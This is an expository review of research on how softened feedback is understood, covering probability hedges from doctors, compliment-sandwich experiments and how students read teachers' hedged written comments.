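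Researchers asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would possibly suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same about deafness. They had excluded another 131 people who considered insomnia worse news than deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so participants had no statistical reason to think one more likely. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100%, in steps of ten, matched what the doctor thought, and the researchers averaged each person's best-matching probability across participants. Finally, participants said whether the doctor had used the word "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to be tactful.

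| How participants took "possibly" | Best match for insomnia | Best match for deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 0.57 (669 people) | 0.55 (324 people) |
| The doctor was being tactful | 0.71 (141 people) | 0.74 (486 people) |
| Everyone | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Only 17.4% of participants thought the doctor was being tactful in the remark about insomnia, but 60% thought so for the remark about deafness. For both conditions, participants who thought the doctor was being tactful gave higher probabilities. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times showed no severity bias, with probability estimates averaging 0.57 for insomnia and 0.56 for deafness.

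The table also shows how much of the bias comes from people interpreting the doctor's motive differently. If 60% of participants had interpreted the remark about insomnia as tactful, and the average for each interpretation had stayed the same, the overall figure for insomnia would have risen from 0.59 to about 0.65, closing most of the gap with the 0.67 for deafness.

This supports the explanation, but the experimenters did not control which participants thought the doctor was being tactful. Participants reported the doctor's motive after judging the probability, so some may have settled on a high number first and then chosen the motive that fitted it. The overall bias was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Participants who thought the doctor was being tactful differed more from those who did not, giving estimates about 14 percentage points higher for insomnia and 19 for deafness.

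The same thing seems to happen with criticism. *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2005) found that people took "possibly" and "probably" to mean higher likelihoods in criticisms and impositions than in remarks that threatened nobody's face. An author told that a plot is "possibly" too thin may take that to mean it is too thin.

### Whether speakers really are being tactful

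Neither experiment shows that the listeners were wrong, because the imaginary doctor had no probability in mind to compare their answers with. If real speakers often say "possibly" when they mean "probably", listeners who adjust for it are recovering the speaker's judgment well. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a study by Youmans of American English speakers, in which 39% of probability words served to manage face rather than to convey likelihood.

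Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, tested what speakers intend. They gave 132 Americans scenarios in which a friend faced a 50% chance of a bad outcome, either a second-hand car breaking down or shares losing value. Participants chose one of seven phrases to tell the friend, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable". They then reported whether they had wanted to convey the probability they had in mind, be tactful, or be cautious in case they were wrong. In about 42% of the answers, the reported intention was tact or caution.

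| What the speaker wanted | Understated the risk | Chose "evenly probable" | Overstated the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To convey the probability (136 answers) | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| To be tactful (69 answers) | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| To be cautious (41 answers) | 44% | 20% | 37% |

Tactful speakers understated the risk about four times as often as those who wanted only to inform, so listeners are right to suspect that tact can hide bad news. But most tactful speakers did not understate the risk, and about a third overstated it. For the shares, more of them overstated the risk (35%) than understated it (26%). A listener who raised the estimate whenever a speaker was tactful would have corrected in the right direction in only 27 of the 69 cases.

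These speakers reported their own motives after choosing a phrase, and tact is a flattering explanation for playing down a risk. They also had only seven phrases to choose from, while a real friend could be tactful in other ways, such as offering to help with the repairs. Still, the correction listeners make is sensible on average, though unreliable in any one case.

### The effort of allowing for politeness

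Bonnefon and colleagues conclude in their 2011 review that politeness also uses up mental resources and leaves people less sure what the speaker meant. In one experiment, participants interpreted sentences such as "some people hated your talk", where "some" might be a kind way of saying "most". Half of them did this while remembering a pattern of dots, which was meant to leave them less attention for considering whether the sentence was polite.

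The review points out that this confusion can be useful when little is at stake. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings*, a press release about the review, gives the example of telling a friend with a questionable haircut that it is "really unique". The confusion is more dangerous when a pilot has to handle an emergency or a patient has to choose a treatment. People also have strong reasons to be polite in these situations, for example to avoid telling a superior that something is wrong.

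Some airlines have trained staff to be more assertive, though according to the press release it is unclear whether the training works. Bonnefon suggests that if a certain tone of voice usually accompanies politeness, pilots could learn to treat that tone as a warning. That might help in a cockpit, but written feedback has no tone of voice.

### Teachers' comments in a second language

Readers who are less fluent in a language might find indirect criticism even harder to understand. *The Effects of Second Language Status on the Comprehension and Perception* (Hansen, 2008) tested how native and non-native English speakers at university understood and perceived teachers' written comments. The research was later published as a journal article (Baker and Bricker, 2010). The students read two essays with direct, indirect or hedged comments from a teacher. They decided whether each comment asked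 for a correction, made the correction if it did, and gave their impressions of the teacher and the paper.

Both native and non-native speakers recognised the purpose of direct comments faster than that of indirect or hedged ones. Both groups were slowest and least accurate with indirect positive comments. A positive comment presumably requires no correction, so a student who misread one would have taken a compliment as a request for changes. This is the same kind of error as taking "possibly" to mean that deafness is certain.

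Surprisingly, both groups took longest to make corrections when the comments were direct. Students who quickly see that a teacher wants a change evidently don't always make it quickly, so a fast response to a comment is not good evidence that the student understood it.

The students' impressions of the paper come closest to testing whether readers can work out what the teacher thought. Non-native speakers were more likely to give a paper an A when its comments were hedged and a C when they were indirect. Both kinds of wording soften criticism, but they had opposite effects on the grade, perhaps because a hedge makes a fault sound less serious, while a question such as "Could you check the spelling?" doesn't, and also implies that the student should have noticed it. We can't tell from the grades which wording misled the students without knowing what grade the teacher had in mind.

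A similar experiment in Iran found no clear effect of directness. Saidi and Khosravi (2013), in *Directness Types and the Possible Effect on EFL Learners' Perception*, gave each of 120 students of English one of three versions of an essay with six comments, three positive and three negative. One direct comment, for example, was an instruction to change a preposition, and one indirect comment was "I think spelling should be checked". The students said whether each comment was positive or negative and whether it required a correction.

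| Version of the comments | Correctly identified as positive or negative (out of 6) | Correctly identified as needing a correction or not (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.42 | 4.17 |
| Indirect | 3.85 | 3.87 |
| Hedged | 4.00 | 3.95 |

Saidi and Khosravi conclude that teachers might as well be polite, since directness made no significant difference. But students who got direct comments did slightly better on both measures, and with only 40 students per version, the experiment would miss a real difference of this size more than half the time. Guessing would earn 3 out of 6, so even the students with direct comments did not do very well. Some hedged comments were also in odd English, such as "Imagery is used nearly great", which could confuse students for reasons unrelated to politeness. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that softening is harmless. It also tested only whether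 students could tell praise from criticism, and a student could get all six right without knowing how good the essay was.

### Why readers allow too little or too much for tact

Both kinds of error fit one simple equation:

recovery error = softening − allowance

Softening here is how many points kinder the words sound, taken literally, than the judgment behind them. The allowance is how many points the reader takes off in case the writer is being polite. If a manager rates an employee 3 but her words suggest 7, the softening is four points. An employee who takes off one point guesses 6, so his recovery error is +3. If she rates him 7 and says so plainly, there is no softening, but an employee who still takes off three points guesses 4, so his recovery error is −3.

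The seriousness of the news isn't enough to predict whether readers will allow too little or too much for softening. Bad news is softened the most, so readers may allow too little for it, as they did in the performance reviews, where the gap grew as the feedback became more negative. But the severity bias, which leads readers to allow too much, also grows as the news gets worse.

Wishful thinking does not explain the difference either. Employees want to hear that they are doing well, but people also want to hear that they are not going deaf, and they still took "possibly deaf" to mean a higher probability. Schaerer and colleagues' finding about employee bias is also evidence against this explanation.

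A better predictor may be whether the reader can see how bad the news is. A doctor names deafness openly, and the patient knows it is serious. Only its probability is in doubt, so the patient has reason to suspect tact. An employee told to work on his time management can't tell whether this is a small suggestion or a warning that he might lose his job. The softening hides the severity that would have led him to suspect softening. On this account, worse news makes both writers and readers adjust more, but readers can do so only when they can see how bad the news is.

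Readers' beliefs about the speaker also affect how they interpret feedback. Readers who expect kindness discount praise, which helps them if they are right about the speaker and misleads them if they are wrong. Mental effort should also help in some cases and mislead in others. A busy reader who takes the words literally will miss bad news behind a polite phrase, but will correctly understand a doctor who is unsure.

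These explanations are based on comparisons between experiments that differed in much more than how visible the bad news was. The employees received a whole review, while the people imagining a doctor interpreted a single word and had to think explicitly about what he believed. A direct test would use the same hedge for minor and serious faults and tell only half the readers how serious each fault was. If visibility matters, readers who know that a fault is serious should allow more for tact than those who don't.

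A single chatbot reply could then cause both errors. Suppose the reply about the short story had added that its plot was "possibly" too close to a well-known novel. The author, knowing how serious copying would be, might decide that the model was sure and was breaking the news gently, even if it was only guessing. The same author could read that the ending might not feel "fully earned", miss how serious that fault is, and plan to adjust a paragraph or two.

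## Experiments on the compliment sandwich

A compliment sandwich puts praise before and after criticism, which can soften the criticism without changing its wording. Guides for managers, teachers and doctors often recommend it. *Feedback sandwiches affect student perceptions but not performance*, a University of Tasmania post on a teaching blog, describes the usual disagreement, in which supporters think the sandwich builds trust and critics think it dilutes the main message. Researchers have tested it in feedback on office work, maths problems, medical notes and imagined essays.

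### What people think of sandwiches

In an early test, Davies and Jacobs (1985) asked participants how credible and desirable they found four orders of feedback, and how strongly they reacted to each. *Sandwich With a Side of Motivation* (Dolan, Fleming and colleagues, 2022) reports that people found the sandwich more useful and effective than other orders. But *Should You Order the Feedback Sandwich?* (Henley and DiGennaro Reed, 2015) points out that Davies and Jacobs did not measure whether anyone's work improved. A high credibility rating is also hard to interpret, since a reader who believes the criticism may also believe the praise added to soften it.

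People can be wrong about how much a compliment sandwich helps them. Parkes, Abercrombie and McCarty (2013) ran two studies, with samples of 20 and 350, in which third-year medical students practised writing patient notes and got written feedback from other students. *Effects of Positive and Negative Feedback Sequence on Work Performance* (Choi, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the three feedback formats used in those studies: criticism with a positive comment before and after it, criticism with one only before or only after, and criticism with none. The students believed they improved most after sandwiches, but their notes showed no difference between the formats. The criticism was fairly neutral in tone, so there may have been little for the praise to soften.

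Not everyone prefers a sandwich, either. *The influence of feedback statement sequence and goals on task performance* (Slowiak and Lakowske, 2017) compared three orders of feedback with no feedback, and 47% of participants liked the session that began with criticism best. *Feedback conversations* (Robb, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2023) surveyed students and found that their preferences varied with their level of education.

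### The order of praise and criticism

Henley and DiGennaro Reed tested whether the order of feedback affects how people work. Eight undergraduates folded brochures, stuffed envelopes, collated packets and filed timesheets in five-minute sessions. They first worked without feedback so the researchers could record their normal speed. Each student then heard a different order of feedback for each of three tasks and got no feedback on the fourth. The researchers varied which task went with which order.

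The experimenter gave the feedback aloud and in private, always in the same three parts: a specific compliment (such as "I like how you kept the brochures in a neat pile"), a general one (such as "You are doing a wonderful job"), and a specific correction. Four students heard this just before their next session on the same task, and the other four heard it straight after each session. The table shows the average change from normal speed over the last three sessions. The final column averages all eight students.

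| Order | Feedback before the next session | Feedback straight after | All eight students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, praise, praise | −1.9% | +3.4% | +0.8% |
| Praise, correction, praise (the sandwich) | −9.4% | −1.1% | −5.3% |
| Praise, praise, correction | −19.8% | −14.2% | −17.0% |
| No feedback | +6.8% | −17.8% | −5.5% |

The sandwich ranked second of the three orders in both groups, and across all eight students it did about as well as giving no feedback. Henley and DiGennaro Reed conclude that it isn't the most effective order. The averages support this, but three of the eight students worked faster with the sandwich than with the correction first, and a five-to-three split could easily be due to chance.

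The bottom row of the table is another reason for caution. Neither group got feedback on that task, yet their results differ by almost 25 percentage points, far more than the difference between the sandwich and the correction-first order in either group. Each student also received feedback in each order on only one task, so the effect of the order is hard to separate from the effect of the task. And the corrections were about quality, while the researchers measured speed. A student who took more care with the timesheets after a correction might have worked more slowly and scored worse.

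Slowiak and Lakowske tested the same three orders of feedback on medical transcription, giving the feedback in a break after every 12 minutes of work. People did better with feedback than without it, but the order made no significant difference.

The order of comments made no clear difference to motivation in Dolan and colleagues' experiment either. They asked 155 students to imagine getting 60% for a paper, along with three comments: "The structure of your paper is good", "You have the potential to do good work" and "Your understanding of the content is incorrect". Each student saw the comments in one of the six possible orders, then answered 12 questions about motivation on seven-point scales. Compared with students who saw a sandwich, those who saw the criticism first scored 0.25 points higher and those who saw both compliments first scored 0.06 points higher, but neither difference was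 statistically significant.

These comparisons adjusted for how the students felt after reading the feedback. That is questionable, because if a sandwich motivates people by making them feel better, the adjustment would hide some of its effect. However, it may not have hidden much. In a companion experiment with 288 students, Dolan, Keppel and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Feedback Sequencing on Emotion Regulation Processes*, found no effect of order on positive or negative emotion. Students who read a sandwich did not feel reliably different from students who read no comments.

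A more recent field experiment, Kinne's *Good or Bad News First?* (2023), did find that order affects motivation. It involved 225 students at the University of Munich who were about to sit an exam. Three days before the exam, 181 of them learned their best and worst topics on a set of practice questions, in random order. Those who got the good news first were about 0.29 standard deviations more motivated to study after reading both.

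The difference arose because students who got the bad news first lost motivation, and the good news that followed didn't fully restore it. Students who had already read some praise showed no such fall. This supports opening with a compliment, but each student got only one piece of praise, so the experiment can't show whether a closing compliment adds anything. Order had no significant overall effect on exam grades, but only 140 of these students reported a grade, and the results are compatible with an effect as large as 0.36 standard deviations.

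Kinne's students faced a real exam, while Dolan and colleagues' students imagined a paper in an unnamed class, which could explain why motivation changed only in Kinne's study. Kinne also showed the two pieces of feedback on separate screens a few minutes apart, so students had time to absorb the first before reading the second. A chatbot's praise and criticism arrive together, as they did in the feedback on the imagined paper.

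### What the praise adds

Researchers can test whether the position of the praise matters by comparing the sandwich with other orderings of the same praise and criticism. They have to compare it with the same criticism alone to find out whether the praise itself matters.

*Sandwich feedback* (Prochazka, Ovcari and Durinik, 2020) compared the compliment sandwich with corrections alone and found that the sandwich worked better. The researchers gave 91 university students 12 secondary-school maths problems, then randomly assigned them to three groups. A computer showed one group a description of the mistakes in their methods and solutions. The second group got the same corrections between two general positive statements, and the third got no feedback. Everyone then had up to 10 minutes to prepare for a second set of similar problems. The sandwich group spent more of that time preparing and solved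 more problems than either of the other groups.

Dolan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that sandwiches do not improve performance, but its result was the opposite. However, Prochazka and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the sandwich arrangement helped or whether any positive statements would have done the same. A group that read both compliments before the corrections would have helped to settle this.

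Parkes and colleagues also compared sandwiches with criticism alone, but found no benefit from the sandwiches. One possible reason for the difference is that the maths students could choose how long to prepare, so encouragement could raise their scores by getting them to prepare longer. A student who already understands a mistake in a medical note may gain less from extra effort. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in who wrote the feedback and how easy it was to apply.

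Choi and colleagues found that mixing praise with criticism could even do harm. In their experiment, 120 students at a Korean university assembled virtual mobile phones on a computer and checked the parts for faults. A researcher told each student their percentage of correct checks on two components and commented aloud on each. The comments were both positive, both negative, or one of each in either order.

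| Comments | Average score for correct checks | Negative emotion (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise twice | 16.2 | 1.9 |
| Criticism twice | 14.2 | 3.4 |
| Praise, then criticism | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| Criticism, then praise | 12.5 | 2.8 |

Mixed comments hurt less than criticism alone, as supporters of the sandwich would expect, but the students who got them had the lowest scores. Choi and colleagues conclude that organisations wanting better performance should avoid mixing praise and criticism. Their comparisons between individual groups only partly support this. Students who got praise twice did significantly better than both mixed groups, but the paper doesn't report the same for students who got criticism twice.

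The criticism was also unusually harsh. One comment was "is this the best that you can do?", which gives the listener nothing to correct. Some students in the mixed groups objected that they had heard praise for one component and criticism for the other, though they had done about equally well on both. They could see from their percentages that the comments didn't match.

### Why the results differ

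The effects of feedback vary widely. Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 effect sizes from earlier research and found that feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but made it worse in over a third of cases. If the effects followed a bell curve, those figures would imply a standard deviation of nearly 1, more than twice the average effect. Some of that spread is chance variation in small experiments, but a handful of sandwich trials with different tasks would still probably produce conflicting results, whether or not the sandwich made any difference.

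The studies disagree partly because their comparison groups differed. The sandwich improved performance most clearly when compared with criticism without praise, while trials that kept the praise but changed its position found small or inconsistent effects. This suggests that the praise may matter more than its position, although the medical students' results don't fit this pattern.

Whether the praise is general or specific might matter too. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback works less well when it draws attention to the person and away from the task, so "you have potential" should help less than "the structure is good". The maths students improved with general praise, which doesn't fit that idea well. Dolan and colleagues found no difference in motivation between sandwiches that opened with the specific compliment and those that opened with the general one, but everyone read both compliments.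 None of these trials compared a sandwich made only of general praise with one made only of specific praise.

The delivery and timing of feedback explain less about when the sandwich helps. Written sandwiches helped with maths but not with medical notes or motivation, so writing alone can't account for the benefit. Henley and DiGennaro Reed found no significant difference between giving feedback before and after a session for any of the three orders, but with only four students in each group, they could have missed a large difference.

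Later research has not settled these questions. *A 25-Year Review of Research on Feedback in Organizations* (2024) concludes that feedback research has not yet made coherent, cumulative progress, partly because researchers start from such different assumptions.

### Whether people forget the criticism in the middle

The sandwich trials measured performance, motivation, emotion and preferences, but did not compare how well people remembered the criticism in the middle with how well they remembered the praise at the ends. They therefore did not test a popular argument against the sandwich, that people remember the praise and forget the criticism. That argument comes from experiments on word lists, in which people tend to recall the first few words (the primacy effect) and the last few (the recency effect) better than the rest.

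A word list is a poor model of a compliment sandwich because the words are usually unrelated and equally unimportant, whereas the criticism in a sandwich is often the only part the reader is meant to act on. Three sentences are also much easier to remember than a long list.

The performance results do allow an indirect check. If people forgot the middle of the feedback, criticism should work better at either end. In Henley and DiGennaro Reed's experiment, it worked best at the beginning but worst at the end, and in Slowiak and Lakowske's, its position made no significant difference. Henley and DiGennaro Reed suggest that people may pay most attention to whatever comes first, which would be a primacy effect without a recency effect. But they measured how fast people worked, not what they remembered, so this explanation is speculative.

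Students generally remember criticism better than praise. In *An exploratory field study of students' memory for written feedback comments*, Winstone and Nash (2024) studied 279 students aged 16 to 19 who had received teachers' comments on a practice exam. Two or three days later, the students wrote down everything they could remember of the comments. On average they recalled about one in four. The odds of recalling a criticism were about twice the odds of recalling praise. Some students may have remembered the praise and thought it wasn't worth mentioning, but that would also suggest they saw the criticism as the main message.

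Winstone and Nash mention other research in which people forgot criticism of their personality more readily than praise. An author might therefore forget a remark about lacking talent sooner than a remark about a weak ending. But the teachers' criticism was more like the remark about the ending, and their students did not selectively forget it.

One set of experiments used feedback very close to a sandwich. In *A memory advantage for past-oriented over future-oriented performance feedback*, Nash, Winstone and colleagues had 61 psychology students write short persuasive essays, then showed them 20 criticisms in three sections that each began and ended with brief praise. After five minutes of puzzles, the students wrote down what they remembered. The researchers were studying the wording of criticism. They ignored any praise that students recalled and had no version without praise, so the experiments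 did not directly test the popular claim.

Students remembered criticism of their past work better than advice about what to do next time, even when the content was nearly the same. When they remembered advice, they turned it into criticism 59% of the time. For example, "you should aim to show more awareness of the issues" could become "you didn't show enough awareness" within minutes. These readers seem to have remembered the feedback as harsher than it was written, rather than losing the criticism among the compliments.

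Henley and DiGennaro Reed also describe a nearly opposite argument from critics of the sandwich. People who get sandwiches often may learn the pattern and ignore the opening compliment while they wait for the criticism. They would still hear the criticism, but sincere praise would lose its value.

### How a successful sandwich could still mislead

A student could like a compliment sandwich, feel motivated by it and fix every fault it names, and still believe that a draft the teacher rated 3 was a 6. The maths experiment shows how easily feedback could improve performance without improving students' understanding of their own results. The students who read the positive statements did better, even though the statements had nothing to do with how well they had done.

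Most of these trials would not have revealed whether a sandwich misled participants about how well they had done, because they had other evidence. The students imagining a paper knew that the grade was 60%, the phone assemblers heard their percentages, and the maths students could see their mistakes. Someone who shows a short story to a chatbot may have only the reply to go on. A finding of no harm in such trials is therefore weak evidence that a sandwich is harmless when there is no grade.

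Kinne came closer to measuring what students believed about their work by asking how many points they thought they had scored on the practice questions. After the first piece of feedback, students who had read praise gave estimates half a standard deviation higher than those who had read criticism. After both pieces, the difference had shrunk to −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.20 to 0.15. The day after the exam, students who had read praise first still felt better about the feedback, by almost 0.9 standard deviations.

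The order of praise and criticism strongly affected how students felt about the feedback but had little or no effect on how well they thought they had done. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to start with a compliment, but the criticism in the experiment was blunt. It came with a red thumbs-down and the words "This is your personal weakness, what a pity!", and students learned their worst topic but not how badly they had done overall. Students also revised their estimates more in response to the praise than to the criticism. Nobody received the criticism alone, so the experiment can't show whether adding praise made students think they had done better.

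Nash and colleagues also asked the essay writers to estimate their own grades. After reading 20 criticisms surrounded by praise, the writers gave their essays 50% on average, so the compliments did not convince them that they had done well. But they all read the same prepared comments regardless of what they had written, so there was no real grade for them to infer. A test of how compliment sandwiches affect readers' ability to infer a rating would need real ratings and the same criticism with and without the praise.

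## How students read softened comments from teachers

Most of the experiments on sandwiches and hedges used comments that researchers had written in advance, whereas a teacher's comments on coursework respond to what the student wrote, and the teacher has an opinion of the work that the student may want to know. Researchers have collected marked drafts and interviewed the students who received them, and the findings of two of these studies conflict on whether softening causes confusion.

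### Two studies that disagree

Hyland and Hyland (2001), in *Sugaring the pill: Praise and criticism in written feedback*, analysed the written feedback that two teachers gave over a whole course in English as a second language. Praise was the most common kind of comment, but the teachers often used it to soften a criticism or suggestion. They also hedged criticisms, turned them into questions, and presented them as personal opinion. The comments were sometimes so indirect that some students did not understand them. Lazar and Ryder, in *Speaking the same language*, list hedges such as "a little", "it seems" and "I wonder", and say that students were often unsure whether they had to act on the comments.

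Fiona Hyland's *Dealing with plagiarism when giving feedback* describes teachers of English as a second language who hinted at plagiarism and whose students misunderstood them. These teachers know that ideas about plagiarism differ between cultures, so they may be reluctant to raise it. Suppose a teacher writes that a paragraph "doesn't sound like you". A student could take this as a remark about style and copy again in the next essay, where another teacher might treat it as misconduct.

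In *Feedback on Feedback*, Treglia (2008) disputes the conclusion that softening is a serious source of misunderstanding. She counted 385 comments by two teachers on two essay assignments at an American community college. Directives made up 52.7% of the comments, softened comments 15% and praise 21.8%, and the rest were mostly clarifications and personal notes. She then interviewed the 14 students for about an hour each, with their marked essays in front of them. They said they understood and used softened and direct comments equally well. Nine preferred softened comments, three preferred direct ones, and two said it made no difference.

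| | Hyland and Hyland | Treglia |
|---|---|---|
| Students followed closely | 6, all second-language | 14, first- and second-language |
| Comments counted | 495 | 385 |
| Praise, as a share of all comments | 44% | 21.8% |
| Share of criticisms and suggestions that teachers softened | 68% | 22% |
| How students took praise before criticism | Obvious and insincere | Sincere |

The 22% in the table excludes praise and miscellaneous notes. Jane and Adam wrote 261 comments that criticised something or asked for a change, and softened 58 of them. The 68% for the earlier study was presumably calculated the same way, since praise alone made up 44% of the comments there.

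Treglia's students saw much less of the formula that the other students complained about, so they had little reason to grow suspicious of it. Only 12 of the 385 comments followed a paired pattern, such as praise and then criticism, which is fewer than one per student.

### Opposite readings of the same teacher

Treglia's interviews also contain signs of the confusion that she says was absent. Jane wrote to one student, Yvette, "maybe you need to add a second quote here". Yvette said that "maybe" meant she didn't have to. By contrast, when Jane commented that a quotation was incomplete and made no sense, Yvette took it as a mistake to fix. Jane wrote to another student, Juan, "I'm not sure that you are on the subject here". Juan concluded that he was off the topic, because Jane hadn't said he was on it.

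Yvette took the hedge literally and Juan ignored it, and either could have been right. If Jane thought a second quotation was optional, Yvette understood her, but if Jane was being tactful about a serious gap, Yvette underestimated the fault. Treglia interviewed the teachers about their general approach but does not report what Jane meant by these two comments. Yvette's revision doesn't settle the question either, because she rewrote the whole passage anyway.

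One of the students who preferred direct comments, a 23-year-old with an A average, said that if a teacher wrote "maybe," he might leave the passage as it was. He also said that the "but" in "I like this but you need to fix it" cancels the compliment. Treglia attributes this to a rigid idea of revision, in which everything is either correct or incorrect. Whatever the reason, the student might not make a necessary correction if a teacher hedged it to be kind.

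Other students had no trouble. Kim, who had been in the United States for only six months, read "I think 'separate' is a more precise word" and understood that Jane was certain and being considerate. This supports Treglia's position, because it shows that a second-language student can recognise tact in English.

Direct comments on particular faults could also leave students guessing what a teacher thought of the rest of an essay. Adam was the blunter of the two teachers, and two-thirds of his comments were directives. Francisco got a C for an essay he considered perfect, and assumed Adam had found nothing good in it. Bart, who got a C on both essays, took the lack of praise to mean the opposite, that whatever Adam had not marked must be good. When Treglia jokingly asked whether those parts were good or excellent, Bart said they were excellent.

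Joann, another of Adam's students, came closest of all the students to asking for a verdict. A list of corrections was not enough for her, and she wanted him to tell her "is it good or is it bad?"

### Whether a lot of praise makes it less believable

Treglia suggests that the students in the earlier study doubted their teachers' praise because there was so much of it. The figures fit this explanation, since praise made up about twice as large a share of the comments received by the students who doubted it. Bart made a similar point, telling her that if a teacher keeps praising a student, "it's like dressing someone in a borrowed robe".

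The amount of praise matters less to a reader than how closely the praise follows the quality of the work. Suppose half the passages in a pile of essays are good and half are weak. One teacher praises 40% of the good passages and 40% of the weak ones. Another praises 80% of the good passages and none of the weak ones. Both praise 40% of all passages, but the first teacher's praise is unrelated to quality, while every passage the second teacher praises is good.

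This could explain the disagreement without reference to how much teachers praise. Hyland and Hyland found that their teachers often praised to soften criticism, so the praise depended partly on whether criticism was coming. Students who noticed this had good reason to discount the praise. Silver and Lee's *What does it take to make a change?* cites other researchers who think praise has to be credible and informative to work. Neither quality depends directly on how often a teacher gives praise.

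Students of the same two teachers also reacted differently to praise. *The Effects of Praise in Written Feedback* (Coca, 2019) reports that some students in the Hyland and Hyland study called the praise useless or insincere, while others found criticism hard to take without it. The amount of praise in the course can't fully explain that difference. Coca also describes an earlier experiment by Cardelle and Corno (1981), in which 88% of students preferred a combination of praise and criticism, and none wanted praise alone. Those preferences don't show whether the students believed the praise.

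In the most extreme case, described in *Exclusively Positive Responses to Student Writing*, Zak gave one writing class only praise and acknowledgement, and another the usual mix of praise, criticism and corrections. The two classes performed about equally well. The students who received only praise may still have trusted their teacher less, because students can improve through practice while ignoring what the teacher writes. Zak compared only two classes, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

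Treglia's explanation is possible but untested, and she calls for more research. The two courses differed in country, teachers, students and how praise was used, as well as how much was given. A teacher could separate the effects of use and quantity by doubling the amount of praise in one class while giving it only to passages that deserve it. If students still came to doubt the praise, the quantity would be the cause.

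### Good revisions without a clear understanding

Researchers often judge comments by what students change in the next draft. In *The Influence of Teacher Commentary on Student Revision*, Ferris (1997) examined more than 1,600 comments on 110 first drafts by 47 advanced students of English as a second language, then checked how the comments affected the revised drafts. Coca reports that 97% of the 163 summary comments that included praise led to no change.

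Coca presents this as a harmful effect of praise, because the changes students did make usually improved their papers. But a student who reads "a strong introduction" and leaves the introduction alone has understood the comment. The 97% figure would be more worrying if the summary comments had also asked for changes, because the praise might then have distracted students from the request. The figure doesn't separate such comments from simple compliments, so it is weak evidence about softening.

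Nurmukhamedov and Kim (2010), in *‘Would you perhaps consider …’*, compared four kinds of comment on essays by second-language students: statements of a problem, direct instructions, questions and hedged suggestions. The hedged suggestions were associated with substantial and effective revisions. The researchers also used stimulated recall interviews, in which students look at a comment again and describe what they were thinking when they dealt with it. The interviews suggested that students could find the hedges hard to interpret because their purpose was unclear.

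The two results are compatible, because a student who reads "would you perhaps consider adding an example?" can add an excellent example while believing that the teacher only mildly wanted one. The hedges also may not have caused the good revisions, since teachers might hedge more when asking for a large change than when correcting a verb.

Other studies of revision had mixed results. Treglia reports that softening made no noticeable difference to how much or how well her students revised. Gascoigne (2004), in *Examining the Effect of Feedback in Beginning L2 Composition*, repeated Ferris's study with beginners and found that instructions of four or five words tended to produce successful revisions. Beginners may do better with short instructions because they have less to decipher. That would fit Hansen's timed experiment, in which students recognised the purpose of direct comments fastest.

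Teachers may also give their softest comments on the problems that matter most for revision. In a later review, *Feedback on second language students' writing*, Hyland and Hyland say that teachers are more reluctant to criticise students' ideas than their choice of language. A student could then receive a page of plain grammar corrections and one gentle question about the argument, and conclude that grammar was the main problem.

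### What students read between the lines

Students also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Ken Hyland (2013), in *Student perceptions of hidden messages in teacher written feedback*, interviewed 24 undergraduates in Hong Kong twice each, the second time about particular assignments. He found that they inferred messages about the importance of accurate English, the role of writing in their discipline and in learning, the value of feedback, and their relationship with the teacher.

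When lecturers in science or business left grammatical errors uncorrected, many students decided such errors were acceptable as long as the meaning was clear. Students who received only a grade tended to think feedback was unimportant or that the lecturer wasn't interested in them. One business student who got a single line of comment concluded that the tutor "doesn't care".

These messages show how much a student can infer from very little, though they were not about softened criticism. The inferences could easily be wrong. A lecturer with hundreds of essays to mark might care about grammar but have no time to correct it. Hyland says he was studying students' interpretations and that the tutors might disagree with them.

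Two students described trouble telling what their teachers thought of their work. A civil engineering student was pleased with a high grade but didn't know what the lecturer had liked. A chemistry and psychology student received disappointing grades with comments to the effect that the work was good, and no explanation of what was missing. Without the grades, that student would have had only the kind comments to judge the work by.

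### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are useful for learning how a misreading arises. They showed that Yvette thought "maybe" made a suggestion optional and that Bart took silence for approval, neither of which a count of revisions would have revealed. Researchers can then design experiments to test these habits.

Interviews with a few students can't establish how common a misreading is. None of Treglia's 14 students doubted their teachers' sincerity when a compliment came before a "but". Even if she had chosen them at random, which she didn't, that result would be compatible with nearly one student in five having such doubts. *The Impact of Teacher Written Feedback on ESL Writers*, a New Zealand thesis, analyses one breakdown in communication for each of six students. Because the thesis presents its cases this way, the number of breakdowns doesn't show how many of the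 teachers' comments went wrong. The thesis traces the breakdowns to differences in how teachers and students valued feedback, which plainer wording might not have fixed.

The interviewer's questions can also influence the answers. Treglia asked a student, Erika, whether she thought her teacher was being honest, and Erika nodded. Saying no would have been awkward because the teacher was still grading her work. When Treglia asked Juan whether Jane was really unsure or was trying to be kind, he answered "Probably", which could mean either. Ken Hyland warns that students may present an idealised version of themselves in interviews.

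A larger problem is that students who have misunderstood a comment may not know it. Treglia's finding that softened and direct comments were equally clear rests on students' own reports of what they understood. Green (2019), in *What students don't make of feedback in higher education*, tested understanding more strictly with one Indonesian master's student in Britain, whom he calls Lovely. She read the feedback on a practice assignment until she felt she understood it as well as she could. Then she had to put each comment into her own words and say what it meant for her next assignment. Green and two other academics had separately interpreted the same comments and agreed in substance on all but one.

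Lovely understood from one comment that she had only partly done what the assignment asked. She missed the main reason, which was that she hadn't set two writers' opposing views against each other. Another comment said that her essay had criticality but limited synthesis. She took "criticality" to mean criticising people, and thought she should have disagreed more with her sources. The academics thought she needed to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of the arguments, but she planned to read more.

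Green's study shows that a student can read a comment carefully, feel finished with it and still misunderstand it. It doesn't show that softening misled Lovely, because the main obstacle in the comment she received was an academic term, "criticality". She began to understand the term only when the interviewer questioned her about it, in an exchange that Green says was more like a tutorial than a research interview.

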